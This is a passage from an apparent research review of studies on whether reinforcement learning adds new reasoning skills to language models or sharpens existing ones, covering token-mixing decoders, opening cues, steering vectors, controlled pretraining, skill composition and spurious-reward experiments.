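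### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues next built a decoder, a procedure for choosing tokens, that mixes the base and RL-trained models. At each step, both models receive the text so far. If the same token is most probable under both, the decoder samples from the base model. Otherwise, it takes the RL model's most probable token.

The decoder took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model, or roughly 250 per response, and each of these tokens can change everything the base model writes after it. Accuracy on the 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the RL gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the decoder recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family. Its AIME responses were nearly as long as the RL model's, although the base model wrote 96% of the tokens.

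The researchers then replaced parts of this procedure to see which ones mattered:

| Method on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

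Every response from the mixed decoder began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing this word and generating the rest with the base model recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Some of that could have come from avoiding a random choice at difficult positions, so the third row uses the base model's most probable token there. This added 1.5 points, no more than the variation between repeated runs of the base model. The remaining 3.7 points depended on the RL model's choice of token.

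These shares come from testing the replacements in one order. Later replacements may work better after "Alright" than after another opening, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of those replacements from the effect of the opening.

### What an opening word can do

In other models, the first words of an answer affect accuracy much more. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, searched for effective openings without using the correct answers. From openings the base model was already fairly likely to write, they chose the one that made its answers to the same question agree most often. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by zero RL. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about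 the level of its RL version.

RL also raised the probability of these openings, from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. On the same text, the base and RL models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two positions and little after that. In Olmo, the base model matched the RL model's accuracy when it continued from an opening written by the RL model.

An opening this short contains no mathematics, so it must work by cueing a kind of text the base model can already write. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the reasoning examples generated by other models begin with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested whether this pairing creates the cue by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training dataset and repeating the training. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2% for the same opening after training on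 the original data. "Chicken" had become a cue for reasoning because reasoning followed it in the training data.

Length does not explain the whole effect. The "Okay" opening increased Olmo's average response length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses twice that long and lowered accuracy. Checking phrases appeared in 97% of the responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To".

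Several differences may explain why an opening recovered nearly all of the gain here but only 35% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, shorter responses and mostly harder problems, and they copied the RL model's first word instead of searching for the best opening. The RL training may also matter, since Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on the MATH dataset, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 460 steps on a different set of mathematics problems. If RL on easier problems does little more than select a style, an opening can reproduce most of its gain.

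Different models need different openings. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and they link this to earlier reports that RL also improves Llama models less than others.

### Inserting "Wait" by rule

The RL model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for its base model. Adding the word alone to the base model's responses made them less accurate. When the researchers used a rule that inserted "Wait" where the base model started a new section heading straight after a formula, a position where the two models often differed, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule, which inserted "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", lowered accuracy to 4.3%, and using both rules lowered it to 2.3%.

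A more selective rule inserted "Wait" only where it was already among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy was still only 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model used "Wait" about as often but was much more accurate.

In one response to an AIME 2025 problem, the mixed decoder corrected its answer after the RL model supplied the token "Wait". The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. The mixed decoder had added these to get 118, and the base model's most probable next token would have started a new heading, but the RL model's "Wait" was used instead. The text that followed, most of it from the base model, checked whether the families overlapped, found that both contained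 (0, 0), and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model alone never gave this answer in 16 attempts, although it could factor the equation.

The same replacement did not help in another response, to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The response placed the diagonals along the coordinate axes without justification. After the substituted "Wait", it questioned this assumption but kept it, and reached the wrong answer.

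Words like these were a small share of the tokens that the decoder took from the RL model. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording, 12% concerned mathematical formatting, and only 2% were opening or pause words. Some replacements changed the content. In a problem about a game where players may remove one or four counters from a pile, the base model's most likely next token was "2" and the RL model's was "4".

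The places where the models will differ are easier to predict than what the RL model will write. A classifier using only the base model's confidence and the position in the text found the places of greatest difference with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Running the power sampler only at such places did not raise accuracy. These tests cover only fixed rules and one kind of resampling, so a better method that uses just the base model may still exist.

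### Accuracy without the loss of variety

Yue and colleagues had found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. Zhang and colleagues saw the base model catch up in the same way, but the mixed decoder kept its lead:

| Method on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
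| Mixed decoder | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the decoder led the RL model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It led the base model by almost as much, but that interval just included zero. Changing the RL model's temperature did not close the gap. Using the RL model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest did not close it either. This mixture matched the decoder's pass@1 but reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-8B, where the decoder reached 72.5%, the RL model 66.8% and the base model 68.3%.

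This suggests that much of the RL model's higher accuracy does not depend on its loss of variety. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the RL model wrote 3.2 different openings on average, the decoder 9.7 and the base model 15.6. A low pass@256 for an RL model may therefore understate how useful its individual choices are.

Lucky guesses could account for part of the decoder's lead, because its final answers were more varied than the RL model's. The comparison also matches the number of attempts but not the compute, since the decoder runs both models for every token.

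### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it that other groups had trained with RL. These versions are called SimpleRL and DAPO after their training recipes. At each position in an RL model's responses, the researchers compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO.

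They then let one model write and took tokens from the other wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token:

| RL version | Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
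| DAPO | RL tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens could add or remove the whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gain came from many token choices spread through the text. DAPO, the more accurate version, needed about seven times as many swaps as SimpleRL.

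The base model already ranked most of the RL models' preferred tokens highly. Even where an RL model differed strongly from the base model, its top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% under the base model. Meng and colleagues note that these rare cases may still matter, since the stronger RL model had more of them. A version of the base model trained by imitation differed from it at many more positions than the RL models did.

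*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of each next-token choice in responses by Qwen3-8B. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was almost certain of them, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.67. The model was usually certain of word endings and parts of formulas. The high-entropy tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, often came where the reasoning could change direction, and included "suppose", "since" and "however".

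They then ran zero RL with the DAPO algorithm but used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy to calculate the updates:

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The uncertain positions also stayed largely the same during ordinary training. In responses from a 14-billion-parameter model after training, 87% of the most uncertain positions were also among the most uncertain for its base model, compared with 20% expected by chance.

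These results show which tokens provide the useful training signal. Training on those tokens can also change how the model predicts other tokens, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all its text. The selective training also produced longer responses, which may account for some of the higher accuracy.

### Steering with reasoning vectors

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the steps a model can carry out from the decision about when to use them. They changed the base model's internal activations instead of borrowing tokens.

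They first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents internal activity as a combination of a few features, to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. A category might cover checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they searched for a vector, a fixed list of numbers, that would produce that kind of step when added to the base model's activity. They chose the vectors that made the base model best at predicting the trained model's next token where the two models disagreed.

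During generation, the trained model processes the same text as the base model. If both predict the same next token, nothing changes. If their predictions differ, the trained model's activity determines the category, and the researchers add that category's vector to the base model, which then produces the token. A small additional network sets the strength of the vector.

The researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. For the four models trained by zero RL, this steering recovered about 76% of the gain on average, while changing 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports an average of 11%. The four imitation models average only about 8%, but including QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then RL, raises the average to 11%.

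The fairest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, because it was the base model for both kinds of training and the two trained models outscored it by similar margins. On MATH-500, the base model scored 61%, the RL-trained model 96%, and the imitation-trained model 98%. Steering raised the base model's score to 82% with the RL-trained model as the guide, but only to 66% with the imitation-trained model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones.

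Control experiments support the role of the vectors. On two RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. Choosing categories at random recovered only 20% to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The conclusion about existing abilities is less secure. The vectors and the network that sets their strength were both learned from the trained model's token choices, so they may contain some of what RL taught. Steering may also have recovered little of the gain from imitation because the search failed to find good vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Even for RL, the steered 32-billion-parameter model made over four times as many errors on MATH-500 as the model it was meant to reproduce.

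*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes vectors for backtracking that researchers calculated from a base model's activity. Adding these vectors to a reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding them to the base model did not. The base model represented something related to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack, which complicates the idea that base models have these abilities ready to use. Venhoff and colleagues may have had more success because they trained their vectors to change the base model's output.

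### How much a borrowed token carries

About 250 times per response, the mixed decoder takes a token from a model that has had the full RL training and uses all the text so far to choose it. Similarly, a weak chess player who let a grandmaster choose one move in 25 would win many more games, but the grandmaster would still need years of learning to choose those moves. The low share of borrowed tokens shows that the two models usually agree, but not how much the RL model had to learn to choose well when they disagree.

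As in the 2,000-step proof example, a text can be improbable even when each choice in it is plausible. If the base model had a one-half probability of making each of the 38 choices borrowed from SimpleRL, it would make all 38 about once in 275 billion attempts. This differs from its chance of solving the problem, because many other texts lead to the same answer. Still, knowing that a token ranks in the base model's top three is not enough to tell whether the model could feasibly have produced a whole solution.

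The strongest evidence for sharpening comes from interventions that carry almost no information. The word "Alright" is the same for every problem and cannot contain any part of a solution, so the 35% it recovered must come from abilities the base model already had. The same reasoning applies to the much larger effect of "Okay" on Olmo. The further gain from the RL model's later choices could come from better judgement about when to use existing abilities, as Venhoff and colleagues believe, or from new knowledge about which step is right.

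Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the token replacement with a model that had definitely learned something new, such as a mathematical method missing from its base model's training data. If 4% of its tokens also recovered most of its advantage, sparse differences would not be evidence that RL had only brought out existing abilities.

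## Experiments that control what the model learned before RL

Researchers do not know what data most base models were trained on, so they cannot tell whether a mathematical method was missing from it. For example, nobody outside DeepSeek can check which texts taught DeepSeek-V3-Base to write reflective passages. Researchers who choose the pretraining data themselves can search it for a behaviour. If they find it, RL may only have made the behaviour more common, but if it is absent, RL must have done something more, such as combining pieces that the data did contain.

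Pretraining is expensive, so researchers have trained only small models from scratch for this purpose. Others get partial control more cheaply by adding a known stage of training to an existing model or inventing tasks that its training data are unlikely to include.

### Models pretrained on a known mixture

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM contains short programs that solve school-level word problems. OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code, but in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. Because the formats differ, the researchers could tell which set a solution imitated. They then ran RL with PPO on GSM8K questions, rewarding only correct answers.

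The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched to writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs during the first pass through the questions, when its accuracy also rose the most. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end. With a KL penalty ten times as large, the model kept some of its ordinary-language solutions and reached about the same pass@1, and its pass@64 did not fall, in line with the formula for the optimal distribution.

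RL usually shifted models toward the format that was most accurate before RL, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model started RL with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but RL moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1, and it ended up less accurate than the first model.

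Model size also mattered. After pretraining on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model shifted during RL to answering in ordinary language, although before RL it had used that format least and had been more accurate in the TinyGSM format. It still finished with higher accuracy than the small model. The earlier two-style example held success rates fixed, so the more accurate style always gained. Here the rates could change during training, and the larger model may have had more room to improve in ordinary language.

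RL also improved solutions within a single format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone became more accurate, and its programs followed that dataset's conventions more closely, such as repeating the question in a comment at the top.

Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. After RL on GSM8K, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for a large model that had seen TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, and from 4.8% to 9.6% for one whose only worked solutions came from TinyGSM. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modelled on the MATH dataset, so the first model had seen more relevant material. On AIME problems, pass@1 barely changed but pass@64 improved.

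The switch between formats is a clear case of sharpening, because every format came from the pretraining data. Counting formats cannot show whether the model also found new solutions within those formats.

### Teaching habits before RL

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied whether four behaviors prepare a model for RL: checking a result against the goal, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models that lacked these behaviors improved less under the same training. After further pretraining on text rich in them, a model that had stopped improving under RL could keep improving.

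In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for RL. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They first ran RL on Qwen-2.5-3B with no preparation, and accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. The model's chains of thought also came to include more self-directed questions and more contradictions of its own suggestions, although the reward covered only accuracy and format.

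They then fine-tuned copies of the model before RL, either on dialogues between several characters or on monologues. Both sets of examples contained correct solutions to the same problems.

| Model | RL step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The Qwen model without preparation eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so for Qwen this preparation mostly saved time. For Llama, the gap between the model trained on dialogues and the one trained on monologues was still growing at step 150.

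Since the problems and answers were the same, knowledge of the answers cannot explain the difference. Kim, Lai and colleagues credit the conversational structure. But characters who disagree also check each other's work and propose alternatives, so the dialogues may have contained more of the habits that Gandhi and colleagues had identified. Another experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues suggests that conversational structure and these habits are closely linked. They strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four habits became more frequent.

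### Models that learned only chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where the pretraining data are a known set of games and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people on the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations, in chess moves rather than words, before choosing one. During RL, the models solved puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

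Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen games, was a good guide to accuracy after RL. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 for small amounts of RL and −0.99 for the largest, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with higher accuracy. Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

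pass@1 after RL ≈ level set by the pretraining loss + rate × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds the same amount to pass@1. This gain was larger for models pretrained on more games, so pretraining raised both pass@1 itself and the rate at which it improved with RL compute. The formula applies only while a model is still improving steadily, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

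When the total compute budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining. The best share for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. For the larger models, however, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell, and extra pretraining often raised it more than RL did.

Chess also allowed the researchers to list every legal move in a position and follow its probability. If RL only sharpened, the new probabilities would be a fixed power of the old ones, as in power sampling. RL did sharpen on average, but a single exponent fitted the changes only moderately well, and the best exponent varied widely between positions. Shen and colleagues highlight three kinds of change:

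| Change | What happens during RL | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a known good move | The correct move was already among the three most probable and gains probability | Most common on easy puzzles |
| Surfacing a rare good move | The correct move rises from below 5% into the top three | More common on hard puzzles |
| Reinforcing a wrong move | The correct move stays outside the top three, and the preferred wrong move gains probability | More common on hard puzzles |

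The last two help to explain the flat pass@16. On hard puzzles, RL made some solutions easier to find and others harder.

A move with a probability of 3% turns up at least once in 16 attempts 39% of the time, so a rare move is not necessarily a discovery in the practical sense. But many puzzles require several correct moves in a row, so making rare moves more likely can make a whole solution new in the practical sense, as in the 2,000-step proof example.

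RL also made the models consider more alternatives at each point in their search, but they did not look further ahead and still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves.

### Combining known skills

People who argue that RL discovers new skills often point to tasks that require a model to combine skills it has used only separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings. They taught models individual functions f and g but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). With RL, the models learned to combine the functions and could do so in new settings. Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill made from old ones.

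*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a more tightly controlled experiment, in which the researchers also knew the whole pretraining distribution. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it with RL, rewarding only correct final answers. The RL-trained model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct samples helped at first but soon stopped working.

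In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of solutions to Countdown. After RL, the models generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to arrangements of operations not seen in training. They learned balanced arrangements such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)).

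**Training on single steps.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making a model more reliable at single steps can lead to discovery, which is consistent with the 2,000-step proof example. For instance, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing a five-step task from 0.24% to 17%, because the per-step rates multiply. They call the low starting point a multiplicative barrier.

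To test this, they trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single steps in four invented systems of calculation, then tested them on tasks with two to five steps. In one system, each element is a string of three letters that add like numbers and wrap round after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. Before RL, the models had failed some of the longer tasks in all 128 attempts. After RL, they solved 22.6% of these tasks at least one time in eight, and their success rate on those they solved averaged about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on the whole task well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

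As with other pass@k results, whether this counts as discovery depends on the number of attempts, here 128. A model with a 0.24% success rate would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Average reward started near zero even on single steps, so part of the gain may have come from learning the notation or the answer format. During training, Llama and Gemma also lost some single-step skills they had already mastered, while Qwen lost few.

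Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several arithmetic problems together and obtained a less favourable result, which they note conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it included no chains, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem separately. They conclude that, in their setting, RL could strengthen composition but not teach it from scratch.

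### RL before supervised fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that RL looks like sharpening because of the usual order of training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied RL directly to some copies, and trained others on one worked solution to each of the RL questions before applying RL.

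RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining, raising accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL matched the two-stage method of fine-tuning followed by RL, although the model had seen no worked solutions after pretraining. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the two-stage method, fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

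Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening arises only when RL follows fine-tuning, but their results support a narrower claim. Direct RL and fine-tuning followed by RL ended at about the same pass@32, so RL may have added little after fine-tuning because fine-tuning had already supplied the gain. Direct RL also had to teach the untuned model to answer in the expected format, which can raise pass@32 without any new reasoning. The researchers reduced this problem by including eight worked examples in the untuned model's prompt.

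The conclusion also conflicts with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models were trained with RL directly from base models and still lost coverage at large k. One possible explanation is that modern base models were already trained on many worked solutions late in pretraining, so "direct" RL on them resembles RL after fine-tuning. Another is that 32 attempts are too few to reveal the loss, since it appeared only with more attempts in several of Yue and colleagues' tests.

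The early results were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs did not improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

On the harder MATH problems, direct RL did less well than fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, a larger model and more pretraining. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, was more accurate than the small one both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. Giving the small model another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text during pretraining made its gain from RL much larger, and direct RL then matched fine-tuning on one solution per question.

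Fine-tuning beat both direct RL and the two-stage method on pass@8 and pass@32 when each question had about 23 worked solutions instead of one. But fine-tuning lowered scores on tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

### The edge of competence

The disagreement looks smaller when we measure a task's difficulty against what the base model has learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, does this with models of 100 million parameters. The researchers generated word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which, so they knew how many arithmetic operations each problem needed. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if both its intermediate steps and its answer were right, which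 rules out most lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, no matter which problems the model trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20, by up to 42 percentage points. The base model could occasionally solve the 11-to-14 problems, so the paper describes them as being at the edge of the model's competence. Training on easier problems left the model little to discover, and training on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced too few correct samples to learn from.

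This suggests training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts. As the model improves, problems it could not solve before move into this range, so developers would need to retest it from time to time.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much a model must see of a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, during pretraining before RL can transfer longer reasoning to it. The model learned long problems in one setting but saw only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the transfer failed. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Some of the correct solutions to the harder problems had a different structure from those the model knew in the first setting, so the model was not merely copying old solutions with new nouns.

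**What mid-training adds.** In another experiment, the researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training, which was further training to predict the text of solutions with 11 to 14 operations. For problems of that length, mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, a smaller amount of mid-training followed by heavy RL worked best, beating RL alone by 10.8%. Mid-training made correct solutions common enough for RL to reward, and RL then extended the model's ability to longer problems.

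The same mechanism may explain why RL has usually helped Qwen models more than Llama models. The paper cites a 2025 study in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning data, improved about as much as stronger Qwen models. Results from one family of base models may therefore reflect that family's training data as much as RL.

### When the model knows the parts but not the whole

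Qu proposes measuring, before RL, how often the model produces a complete correct solution and how reliably it carries out each part when told exactly what to do. If the model sometimes produces complete correct solutions, RL can make them more frequent. If it can carry out the parts but almost never combines them, RL works only if a correct combination turns up often enough to earn rewards. If it can't carry out one of the parts, it has to learn that part first, for example through mid-training or imitation.

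Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying G and then F to 48215 gives 78215 and then 82157. Fine-tuning taught three small models either F alone or both operations, and some copies then saw 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. The same GRPO training followed in every case, on problems with two to four operations. The table shows accuracy with one attempt, before and after RL:

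| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

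All three models that had learned F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of them never produced a correct combination and learned nothing from RL. The third, Gemma, did learn, although it had also failed every test problem beforehand, with 64 attempts at each. Qu later found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes among 128,000 samples were apparently enough for it to start learning.

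This could reconcile the findings of Yuan and colleagues with those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. RL may teach composition if the starting model occasionally composes by accident, and fail otherwise. Neither experiment was designed to test that explanation, but Gemma and the two Qwen models differed in this way after the same preparation.

When RL worked, it often raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. For Qwen3-1.7B with both operations and 100 mixed examples, pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%. With 300 examples, pass@64 was already 89% before RL, so most of the improvement was in pass@1, as one would expect from sharpening. Results from the same model, task and algorithm could therefore support either side of the debate, depending on whether the model had trained on 100 or 300 mixed examples.

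Qu's second measurement worked less well. Models trained on G only within mixed examples failed when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the parts reveals anything beyond how often the model solves the whole problem.

### From toy tasks to real mathematics

Researchers know every part of a toy task's solution and how the parts fit together, but a real mathematics problem usually has several solutions, and there is no agreed list of the skills each one needs. The numbers from these experiments, such as the 1% of pretraining data that was enough for transfer, depend on the task and model size and are not estimates for large models.

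The general patterns are more likely to carry over. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their chess study with a 1-billion-parameter language model, saving 14 copies at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of training on mostly mathematical text. Copies with a lower pretraining loss again reached higher accuracy after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The researchers tested only one model size and did not examine which solutions RL had amplified, surfaced or suppressed.

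Evidence on combining skills in mathematics is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills made models good at each one, often with accuracy above 69%, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two skills together. Wang, Li and colleagues had found that training on single steps carried over to longer tasks, but those tasks repeated one kind of operation, so the models never had to work out which skill to use next.

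*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on the skills alone may not be enough for the combinations. The gains in *Composition-RL* are in average accuracy, so they do not show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with many more attempts.

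A large base model's pretraining data contains many solutions that combine several skills. On school and competition mathematics, such a model is therefore probably rarely in the position of Qu's models, which had learned F and G but had not been trained on examples that combined them. It is more likely to be in that position on unfamiliar puzzles, such as those on which ProRL found new solutions, and on research problems that require methods nobody has combined before.

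## The same training with other rewards and other tasks

DeepSeek never trained R1-Zero's base model with a reward unrelated to correctness, so its run cannot show how much of the change depended on rewarding right answers. Other researchers have tried this control on smaller models. Some have also kept a reward for success but replaced mathematics with online shopping, puzzles or chemistry. Their results help show whether RL changes a model's outputs in the same way regardless of the reward, and when it leads to long, self-checking text.

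### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with GRPO on mathematics problems, using rewards that carried less and less information about the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training:

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The reference answer | 29.1 |
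| Majority vote | The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Rewarding correct answers was clearly better on that test, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers also did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse.

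The gain on MATH-500 is large partly because the starting score was low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several such results, argue that a model with improved reasoning should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples. Karan and Du raised the same Qwen model's score from 49.6% to 69.0% just by lowering the sampling temperature, close to the 70.8% it reached after training with random rewards.

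### A habit of writing code

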